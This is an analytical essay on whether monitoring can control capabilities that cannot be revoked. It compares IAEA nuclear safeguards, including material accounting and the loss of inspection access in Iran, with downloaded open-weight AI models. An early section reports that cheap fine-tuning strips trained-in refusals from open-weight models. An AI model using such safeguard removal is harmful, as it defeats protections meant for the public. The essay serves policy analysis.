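# Can monitoring control a capability that cannot be unlearned or revoked?

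## What can be taken back, and when monitoring amounts to control

Most schemes for controlling a dangerous technology rely on monitoring, which is repeated observation, by inspectors, instruments or usage logs, to check whether someone is keeping a rule. Nuclear inspectors monitor stocks of uranium, and AI companies monitor what customers ask their models to do. These schemes usually also assume that if monitoring reveals a problem, someone can take the capability away from whoever has it. This is called revocation, and for many capabilities nobody knows how to do it.

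An inspector can weigh a sealed cylinder of uranium, check the seal and, if the owner agrees to give it up, remove it. But even after the uranium is gone, the engineers who run the enrichment plant still know how to enrich it, that is, to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can be used in a bomb.

A hosted AI model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer sees each request and can close an account. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine. OpenAI published a set of models for download, and it acknowledges in the accompanying *gpt-oss model card* that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

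### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The user downloads what is essentially a very large file of numbers. Today's AI models consist of layers of simple, connected processing units, and each connection has a strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that these strengths are the model's weights. Training sets these weights. The model works through examples from an enormous body of text or images, while an algorithm repeatedly measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

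Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. It is cheap because it starts from weights that already work, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The procedure that turns a general model into a customer-service assistant can also remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that thousands of variants with the safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models. A developer that publishes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter) therefore gives away the results of the expensive training, and recipients pay only for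 the fine-tuning.

### What a capability consists of

A capability usually depends on several things, and what an outside authority can do about each of them varies greatly. A weapons programme needs material, machines, documents and people who have done the work before. Misusing an AI model requires either the weights or a connection to somebody else's copy.

| Ingredient | Can inspectors count it? | Can the holder copy it? | Can an authority confiscate it? | Can anyone switch it off? |
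|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical material | Yes, by weight and measurement | No, only produce more (living cultures excepted) | Yes | No |
| Equipment | Yes | Only by building more | Yes | Often, by cutting power or disabling it |
| Explicit knowledge | No, once it has spread | Yes, at almost no cost | Single copies only | No |
| Tacit knowledge | Roughly, by counting people | Slowly, by working together | No | No |
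| Model weights | Only while the developer holds every copy | Yes, exactly | Single copies only, once published | Only on machines the authority controls |
| Access to a service | Yes, from accounts and logs | No, though users keep the outputs | Yes, by closing the account | Yes |

Fissile material is the easy case, and much of people's confidence in inspection comes from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, considers about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, to be the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Plutonium also can't be copied. Pathogens are harder to control because a culture grows, so seizing one vial achieves little if there is another.

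Equipment is nearly as tractable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios without being as capable as the people they inspect. Knowledge is harder for inspectors to monitor, and its two forms spread at different speeds. Explicit knowledge, which people can write down and store, spreads as fast as a document does. Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold and pass on by working together, so it spreads slowly, which matters a good deal in weapons work.

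Model weights can be copied like a document, but unlike a blueprint, which does nothing until a skilled reader builds from it, a weights file can run on any computer large enough. An inspector cannot tell what a model is capable of by reading the file. Rost notes that tests can show that a model has a given capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

Access to a service is the only ingredient in the table that its provider can withdraw completely and remotely, as the 2026 shutdown of two hosted models illustrated. The provider still cannot take back the answers it has already supplied.

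### Observing, deterring and revoking

People often say that monitoring "controls" a technology when they mean one of three different things. Observing is finding out what a holder is doing. Deterring is giving the holder a reason not to do it. Revoking is removing the holder's ability to do it, whether or not it still wants to. A regime can be good at observing but poor at deterring and revoking.

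The IAEA says its inspections provide credible, though not absolute, assurance that states are keeping their commitments, and deter states from breaking them "through the risk of early detection". Its statement of purpose does not promise to take anything away from states, and it treats deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

Whether the risk of detection deters violations is a separate question. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) examined the likelihood that it will not, unless the violator also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He pressed the point in an essay the following year, which Roberts (2001) reconsidered after four decades of treaties in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the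 agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the cheat worse off than before. Restoration alone deters badly, because the cheat gains if nobody notices and otherwise only returns to where it started.

That argument applies even more strongly when the capability is a file. A government can restore a military balance by rearming, but it cannot undo a model's release, so deterrence depends entirely on punishment, which requires knowing whom to punish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people can run open-weight models outside any monitored environment, which makes misuse harder to trace and prevent.

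Nuclear monitoring also shows a gap between detecting violations and stopping them. Rost rates the IAEA regime "strong" on accountability, because inspectors can use physical measurements to find out what is going on, but only "strained" on correction. Any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, and the IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution finding Iran in breach came years after the violations. The ratings are one analyst's, as Rost acknowledges, but the dates in the Iranian case do not depend on them.

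### The condition

So when does monitoring amount to control, in the sense of stopping the harmful use before it happens? Two things have to be true. The use must need something observable: a material, a machine, a purchase, a request to a server. And the observers must have time to act on what they see. Write *D* for detection time, from the start of the forbidden activity until someone notices; *R* for response time, from noticing until someone actually stops it; and *C* for conversion time, which is how long the holder needs to turn what it has into a usable weapon or harmful act (breakout time, in the case of fissile material). Monitoring controls the capability only if

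*D* + *R* < *C*.

The wording of an American statute comes close to this. The U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements* section, which dates from 1978, requires officials to judge whether approving certain reprocessing of American-supplied nuclear material abroad would significantly raise the risk of proliferation. They must give foremost weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion "well in advance" of when the other state could make a nuclear explosive from the material. The words "well in advance" allow for *R*. The test also applies before approval, when officials can still refuse.

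Suppose inspectors visit a store of restricted material every 30 days, and governments need 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out if any is missing. To gain the most time, the holder removes the material just after a visit. The inspectors discover the loss on day 30, and the response takes effect 60 days later, on day 90.

Suppose first that conversion takes a year. The holder is then 275 days short of a weapon when the response arrives. There is so much slack that the inspectors could come every 300 days and still be in time. They can also afford to be fallible. A response that needs 60 days must begin by day 305, and ten monthly visits fall before then. If each visit has an even chance of noticing the loss, independently of the others, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. At a 10% chance per visit it rises to about 35%. (Independence is a generous assumption.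 Ten visits to the wrong building are no better than one.)

Now suppose that conversion takes a week. The weapon is ready on day 7, more than three weeks before the inspectors return. More frequent inspection would not solve this, because daily visits reduce *D* to one day but *D* + *R* is still 61. Even with continuous monitoring, the response takes 60 days and the holder needs only seven. A response agreed in advance that can be carried out within the week would help, as would slowing conversion, for example by keeping the material in a less convenient form. Inspection may still deter the holder, who knows that the world will find out, but it no longer controls the capability.

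The one-week case is realistic. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make finished bomb components from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the shorter figure with 1945, when by his estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also compared it with the agency's goal of detecting a diversion of such material within one month. A month is longer than the conversion time, but too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its Board and the Board to the UN Security Council. Cochran added that inspections were less frequent than the goal required because resources were scarce and member states were reluctant.

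His criticism seems arithmetically right, though the figure of seven to ten days rests on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes on dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. Many states would take far longer. But those assumptions also show how leftover knowledge affects the calculation. Inspectors cannot seize what a dismantled programme's engineers remember, and that knowledge shortens *C*, leaving everyone else less time to notice and respond.

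For a downloaded model, the sum depends heavily on the type of harm. If the model can do the damage by itself, as it might in a cyberattack, *C* may be little more than the time needed to fine-tune and start it, and there may be nothing to observe until the attack begins. If the aim is a biological weapon, the user still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. It is difficult to assess how much those material barriers still hold people back, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

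### Is it enough to watch what stays scarce?

Some writers think monitoring can control a capability that cannot be revoked, because using it usually still requires something that can be counted. A holder who cannot get that thing cannot use the knowledge. Nuclear control has relied on this reasoning for decades, since the physics is in textbooks but plutonium is hard to obtain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and found the same idea in several of them, with advanced chips in place of fissile material. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Baker, one of the writers in her review, argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could be only about as hard as nuclear verification if it focuses on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

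This camp can also say that the alternative, trying to keep a capability from spreading, has a poor record. Hatz recounts Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, one of the most determined attempts any government has made to contain a capability. Keeping models closed also gives up the research and commercial benefits of open weights, which matter most to people with few resources.

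The opposing camp holds that only preventing the first release or acquisition works, because afterwards the holder chooses when to act, conversion may take days, and each new copy must also be monitored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. The nuclear comparison gives the first camp only limited support here. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of control through chips, themselves acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The second limit is more damaging, because someone who downloads the weights skips the large training run that monitoring chips can reveal, and fine-tuning them takes far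 less hardware.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones, although OpenAI has also released open weights with gpt-oss. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grow. Because a model that is already public cannot be withdrawn, the government could act only by restricting the next release or guarding whatever users of the last one still lack.

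## How nuclear inspectors track material, and what a broken record costs

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, track the nuclear material that a state would still need to build a weapon even if it knew the physics. A state that renounces nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which obliges it to declare the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful activities. Inspectors then use physical checks to try to establish whether the state's records match what is in its plants.

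### From declaration to conclusion

Before any material arrives, the state describes each plant to the agency, including its layout and how material will flow through it. Inspectors visit to check the description against the building. The agency then divides the plant into zones, called material balance areas, so that someone can measure whatever crosses each boundary. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the state reports the entries to the agency.

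The operator takes an inventory, typically once a year, by measuring everything in the zone. Inspectors arrive at about the same time to check the operator's list. They count items, weigh containers and take radiation readings from outside them, and they send small samples to a laboratory that can measure the proportions of isotopes precisely. They test some items more thoroughly than others. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel in which inspectors count the items and apply a test with a 50% chance of catching a gross defect.

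A measurement starts to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so they also use seals and cameras. Some power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, and measuring the fuel inside a closed core would be very awkward. If inspectors sealed the core after their last check, they can leave the fuel alone at the next annual check and verify it when the operator opens the core. Seals and cameras protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken verified record of where declared items are and what has happened to them since someone last measured them. A broken seal or a gap in the footage doesn't show that anything is missing, but inspectors must then measure again, which they can only do if they can find the items.

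On return visits, inspectors look for signs of cheating as well as mistakes. An operator could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or record a larger shipment than actually left. Inspectors therefore compare the ledger with the plant's operating records, and the agency matches each shipment one zone reports against the receipt another zone reports. Once a year, the agency uses all this information to draw a conclusion about each state.

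### The balance and its error

At the centre of the system is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

"Receipts" covers every increase, including material that a reactor produces, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and finds 108 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg according to its records, so 2 kg is unaccounted for.

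Whether a 2 kg discrepancy is alarming depends on the plant. If the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be exactly zero, and anything else points to a problem that needs investigating. If the material is liquid, gas or powder, the discrepancy is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. It can even be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained uranium.

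The IAEA glossary lists the standard error that a plant should expect when it closes its material balance. The figures, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. An error of 1% is very good for an industrial process, but it may not be good enough. For a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, it amounts to 8 kg, which is the agency's threshold amount for a bomb, or "significant quantity".

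Suppose the agency sets its alarm so that a plant with no theft triggers it only 5% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the threshold is about 13 kg. A thief who takes 8 kg then has about a 26% chance of setting off the alarm. The theft would have to reach about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, for a 95% chance of detection.

Adding up the balances over several years makes theft easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while thefts accumulate. If the thief takes 8 kg every year and the yearly errors are independent, the total after four years is 32 kg against a standard error of 16 kg, and the chance of an alarm rises to about 64%. By then, though, the thief has enough for four bombs. This is the main reason the agency doesn't rely on accounting alone at such plants. It also uses cameras, which can record somebody removing a container regardless of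 the 1% measurement error.

The significant quantity for uranium depends on its enrichment. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (20% or more), but 75 kg if it is less enriched, because a state would still have to enrich it further. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so neither is a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The timing of inspections also depends on how soon a state could use the material in a bomb. The agency's one-month goal for detecting a diversion, which Cochran criticised as too slow, applies to unirradiated material that a state could use in a bomb directly. The agency estimates that plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months to convert, so inspectors can check it less often.

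### Correct is not complete

The checks described so far test whether what a declaration lists is really there (correctness), but not whether the declaration leaves anything out (completeness). An inspector could verify every line of a declared plant's ledger and never learn of a second, undeclared plant nearby.

The IAEA began serious work on this problem in 1993, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements. The Iraq case did the most to change the agency's methods. The agreements had always covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors lacked the means to look for undeclared material. In 1997 the agency's members adopted a model Additional Protocol, which a state may sign on top of its agreement. It requires the state to report on activities that the older agreements barely cover, including uranium mines,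 certain research that uses no nuclear material, and exports of specialised equipment. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the declared plants.

For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has the protocol, the agency may eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* its nuclear material did. According to early 2020s figures from Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 72 countries, was still evaluating 60 others with the protocol, and limited its conclusion to declared material for 45 without it.

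Even the broader conclusion rests on inspectors finding no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This is weaker evidence than a cylinder's measured weight, and its strength depends on how widely the inspectors could look. A state can restrict what they see without diverting any declared uranium, as Iran did from 2021.

### Iran's two records

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits that included a 3.67% ceiling on uranium enrichment, and more monitoring than its safeguards agreement requires. Inspectors could follow the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. They watched the equipment that makes rotors (the tubes that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of tube). The agency therefore kept separate records of Iran's uranium and its capacity to build centrifuges.

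The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began gradually abandoning its commitments, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never brought into force. Some of the agency's equipment stayed in place at first, but Iran did not respond to requests for access to it. According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its Board that this was seriously compromising continuity of knowledge and that his confidence in maintaining it had been falling. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment provided for under the deal.

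After the removal, the agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and about heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that continuity.

Inspectors could maintain the uranium record for another three years because it rested on the safeguards agreement, under which Iran still admitted them. They came almost daily, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. They were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. But their access to centrifuge workshops had ended in February 2021.

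Completeness had also suffered because Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older version allows the state to wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. That delay can add years to the detection time *D* for a new plant in the condition *D* + *R* < *C*.

### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the visit never took place.

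The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In its September 2025 report the agency acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium as well.

That report gives the last good figures. Inspectors had verified Iran's declarations between 17 May and 12 June, and the agency estimated production up to 13 June from the way the plants had been running. Uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas, came to 9,040.5 kg. Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. Multiplying each batch of hexafluoride by its maximum enrichment gives the most uranium-235 it could contain:

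| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 (0.5 if just under 20%) |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

The stock in the first row worries governments. Its uranium-235 content, about 265 kg, is between ten and eleven significant quantities, which fits Grossi's remark that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, according to the Associated Press in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the stock's 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg is an estimate, but it holds less than 5 kg of uranium-235, so it hardly affects the count.

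The 5% stock contains more uranium-235 than the 60% stock but counts for less than half as many significant quantities, because it needs more enrichment to reach weapons grade. It takes roughly 3,600 kg of natural uranium to provide 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment it takes about 42 kg, and at 90%, the usual level for weapons, about 28 kg. Enriching uranium to 60% therefore removes nearly all of the unwanted isotope.

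The agency's tables give one to three weeks for converting pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal bomb components, usually towards the lower end of that range. All the agency's conversion times assume working facilities, which Iran may no longer have. The bombing damaged the conversion plant at Isfahan, including the area for producing uranium metal. *C* is therefore probably longer than the table's figure, unless Iran has an undeclared replacement.

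### Seventeen months without a count

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, inspections looked as though they might resume. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting all declared plants and material. Inspectors got into several undamaged sites, including the Tehran research reactor. Later that month, the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal came back into force, and Iran halted the Cairo agreement. It formally declared the agreement terminated on 20 November.

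The agency had to rely largely on commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and some of the nuclear sites were hit a second time in the new war.

By June, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but none of Iran's other declared plants during the reporting period. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists what the agency could no longer verify, including the size of the uranium stockpile and whether Iran had suspended enrichment. Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

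The Board voted 21 to three that month, with ten abstentions, for a resolution calling for information on the bombed plants and the uranium. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any resolution. When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Because a veto is likely this time, *R* has no obvious upper limit, at least for a response through the UN.

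Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 describes much the same situation. Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in three months. They could not establish the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or the location of the other 8,599.6 kg of hexafluoride. On a monthly schedule, they would have checked the most enriched material about seventeen times between the first strikes and the report.

### What access could rebuild

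The agency says the centrifuge record cannot be restored, but it wants Iran to help it address the loss of knowledge about the uranium inventory urgently. Both are gaps in observation, so the difference needs explaining.

Inspectors can weigh uranium again after a gap in the record. Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report after an event such as an attack, stating where the material is and what condition it is in. With that report and access, inspectors could find the containers, weigh them, take samples and compare the results with the figures for 13 June 2025. If they found all 440.9 kg, the long gap would matter much less.

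Suppose instead that inspectors find 400 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just short of one significant quantity. It might be under a collapsed tunnel, have leaked from a damaged cylinder, or be in a laboratory that Iran never declared. A measurement error of 0.2% would explain less than a kilogram of the gap. Inspectors would have to dig, sample the rubble and question the operators, and might still not account for all of it. Any enrichment since the strikes would make the accounting harder, because the last trustworthy ledger does not cover it.

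Inspectors have no comparable record for the centrifuges. They could count the more than 20,000 installed at Iran's declared plants before the strikes, but nobody outside Iran was counting how many more its workshops made. About 51 months passed between 23 February 2021 and the strikes. If the workshops had made an extra 100 machines a month (a figure chosen only for illustration), there would be some 5,100 centrifuges that no inspector has recorded. Iran's 125 installed cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, averaged about 160 machines each, so 5,100 would be enough for around 32 more.

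Counting whatever Iran chooses to show would not settle the matter. If inspectors returned and found 3,000 spare machines, they would have no independent total to subtract them from. They could examine factory records, question staff and trace purchases of materials, and might narrow the range a good deal. But those methods rely on documents and people that the inspected state controls, and the missing film would still be missing. (Anyone planning a register of AI chips has the same reason to start counting before the chips disperse.)

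The agency lost the record of both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. Even a perfect recount of the declared stockpile would therefore not rule out a small undeclared plant fed with undeclared uranium. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance that no such plant exists unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol again.

### Iran's reasons, and what a refusal shows

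Iran says it is refusing access because its plants are under attack. In a February 2026 letter, it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador has since argued that safe access to the bombed sites is physically impossible. President Masoud Pezeshkian offered in September to submit to verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. By November, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Iran was refusing to discuss the return of inspections while the American president publicly threatened further strikes on its nuclear facilities.

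A second complaint is about the agency itself. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Araghchi pointed out that attacks had followed the Board's June 2025 resolution within 24 hours, and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information on the nuclear programme, Iran objected that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy.

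Some of this is hard to dismiss, because a hostile air force could use an accurate inventory to find the uranium, just as inspectors do. Grossi has insisted throughout that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but the agency cannot promise that they are safe from attack.

The physical danger is a weaker argument, because it doesn't explain the whole refusal. The agency counts 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect, and for long stretches of 2026 Iran admitted inspectors only to those at Bushehr. Unexploded bombs cannot be the reason for keeping inspectors out of the others. The agency also thinks Iran has no legal grounds to refuse, because no circumstances entitle a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran disputes this, and in November it argued that the law does not require it to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

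None of it shows that Iran has diverted the uranium. Grossi's November statement that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" describes only what inspectors know. A government secretly building a bomb would keep inspectors out, but so would one that feared their findings would guide the next air strike, and the two look alike from the outside. In June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the first strikes, near the new Isfahan plant. That may well be right, but an impression formed from satellite pictures is much weaker evidence than the inspectors' verification of 432.9 kg a year earlier.

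### Did bombs or inspections set the programme back more?

President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Defenders of inspection reply that bombs cannot destroy what Iranian engineers know, and that the strikes left the world unable to see how the engineers are using that knowledge.

The physical damage was large. The agency judged from satellite images that the bombing had extensively damaged the underground enrichment halls at Natanz and destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant, and it expected very significant damage at Fordow. Bombs also destroyed two buildings at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge components. Inspections aren't designed to do such damage to a nuclear programme and never have.

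Inspectors were present while the 60% stockpile grew, but they had no power to stop it. The agency put the increase at 32.3 kg in roughly the last four weeks before the strikes. In the early years of the 2015 deal, the limits Iran had accepted held it back. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to those limits, which gave other governments a reason to keep their side too. "Inspections" in this dispute means inspections together with an agreement, and by June 2025 there had been no working agreement for years. The fair comparison is between the strikes and a new deal that might never have come about.

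The claim about know-how seems right but incomplete. Iran's workforce had built and operated several generations of centrifuge, and the Isfahan site alone employs thousands of nuclear scientists. Araghchi has accused Iran's enemies of assassinating nuclear scientists and members of their families since 2025, but killing some of the experts is unlikely to erase skills that so many others share. Iran still needs machines to enrich uranium, however. Know-how shortens rebuilding because experienced engineers don't have to repeat the mistakes of their first attempt, but the strikes still delay Iran by however long the rebuilding takes.

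How far the strikes set Iran's programme back depends on what survived. A state starting again from ore would need many thousands of centrifuges and a plant that is difficult to hide. A state that still holds 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% needs far fewer centrifuges to reach weapons grade, perhaps few enough to fit in an unmonitored building. If Iran has lost most of its spare centrifuges or can no longer reach the uranium, the strikes probably set the programme back more than inspections could have. If it still has the centrifuges and can reach the uranium, the setback may be quite short, and governments are less likely to notice when it ends.

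## Inspecting a state that keeps its know-how

Like Iran, every state that gives up a weapons programme has experienced engineers. Iraq and South Africa both gave up their programmes and had inspectors in the country afterwards. How much those inspectors had to worry about depends on what a bomb-maker needs to know and how long a country retains that knowledge after the work stops.

### Can a weapon be uninvented?

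MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view. Designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics found in every university library. If design work stops and nobody trains successors, that knowledge disappears with the last designers. A country that wanted the bomb back after, say, two generations would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it from old drawings.

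The article's evidence begins at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists expected a small job, according to the reprint in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

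Some of that growth had nothing to do with tacit skill. The laboratory took on the purification of plutonium, which the planners had not expected. In 1944 its scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than their early samples had, so they had to abandon one of their two bomb designs. They had lacked a fact that anyone could write down once it had been measured. But much of the work was engineering that the physicists had barely thought about, such as casting unfamiliar metals and shaping explosives more precisely than any army had ever needed.

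MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers said a new recruit with a good physics degree took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had only around fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The designers relied heavily on computer models, but they considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. They needed experience to know which parts of a model to trust. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

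The manufacturing plants relied on the same judgment. When a component was scratched, the plant often asked a designer whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these queries a month for each weapon system.

These witnesses had an interest in arguing that "only experience will do", because in the early 1990s the laboratories were trying to ward off a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had every reason to talk up their programs. That seems a fair answer to the charge of bias, but the two sociologists also raise a difficulty that it doesn't resolve. Nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact modern weapons that perform close to the point of failure, whereas cruder, bulkier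 bombs leave more room for error.

### What later programmes had to relearn

The history of other countries' programmes gives a better test, because several of them started with information from an earlier one. If written information were sufficient, those countries should have saved a lot of time. MacKenzie gives approximate dates:

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
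|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Some physicists with wartime experience of producing fissile material |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | A Soviet reactor and training, but no detailed bomb design |

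The spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. Once they had his description, the Soviet leaders decided to build a copy, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, asked for 70 people and was asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

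Britain had Fuchs himself and about twenty colleagues who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote down what they remembered in a working manual, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. In 1944 Britain first planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon. They had set out to make a copy, but the bomb they tested differed from the original.

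MacKenzie and Spinardi note two weaknesses in this evidence. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how many of the four or five years went into learning to design a bomb. Each country's first test also seems to have worked, which casts doubt on the claim that bomb design is very hard to learn without a teacher.

Livermore, which opened in 1952, avoids the first problem because it had American fissile material and access to the Los Alamos files. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. But Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, which makes the failures weaker evidence for the argument. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, blames both the designers' inexperience and their choice of novel materials, and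 the two causes can't be separated.

Pakistan may be the most telling case. According to the news reports that Dennis cites, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two. If that is true, even having both the design and the material did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. American officials also said that Pakistan needed several years to master a design that China had already tested. Secret programmes leave poor records, though, so the case is telling only if the reports are right.

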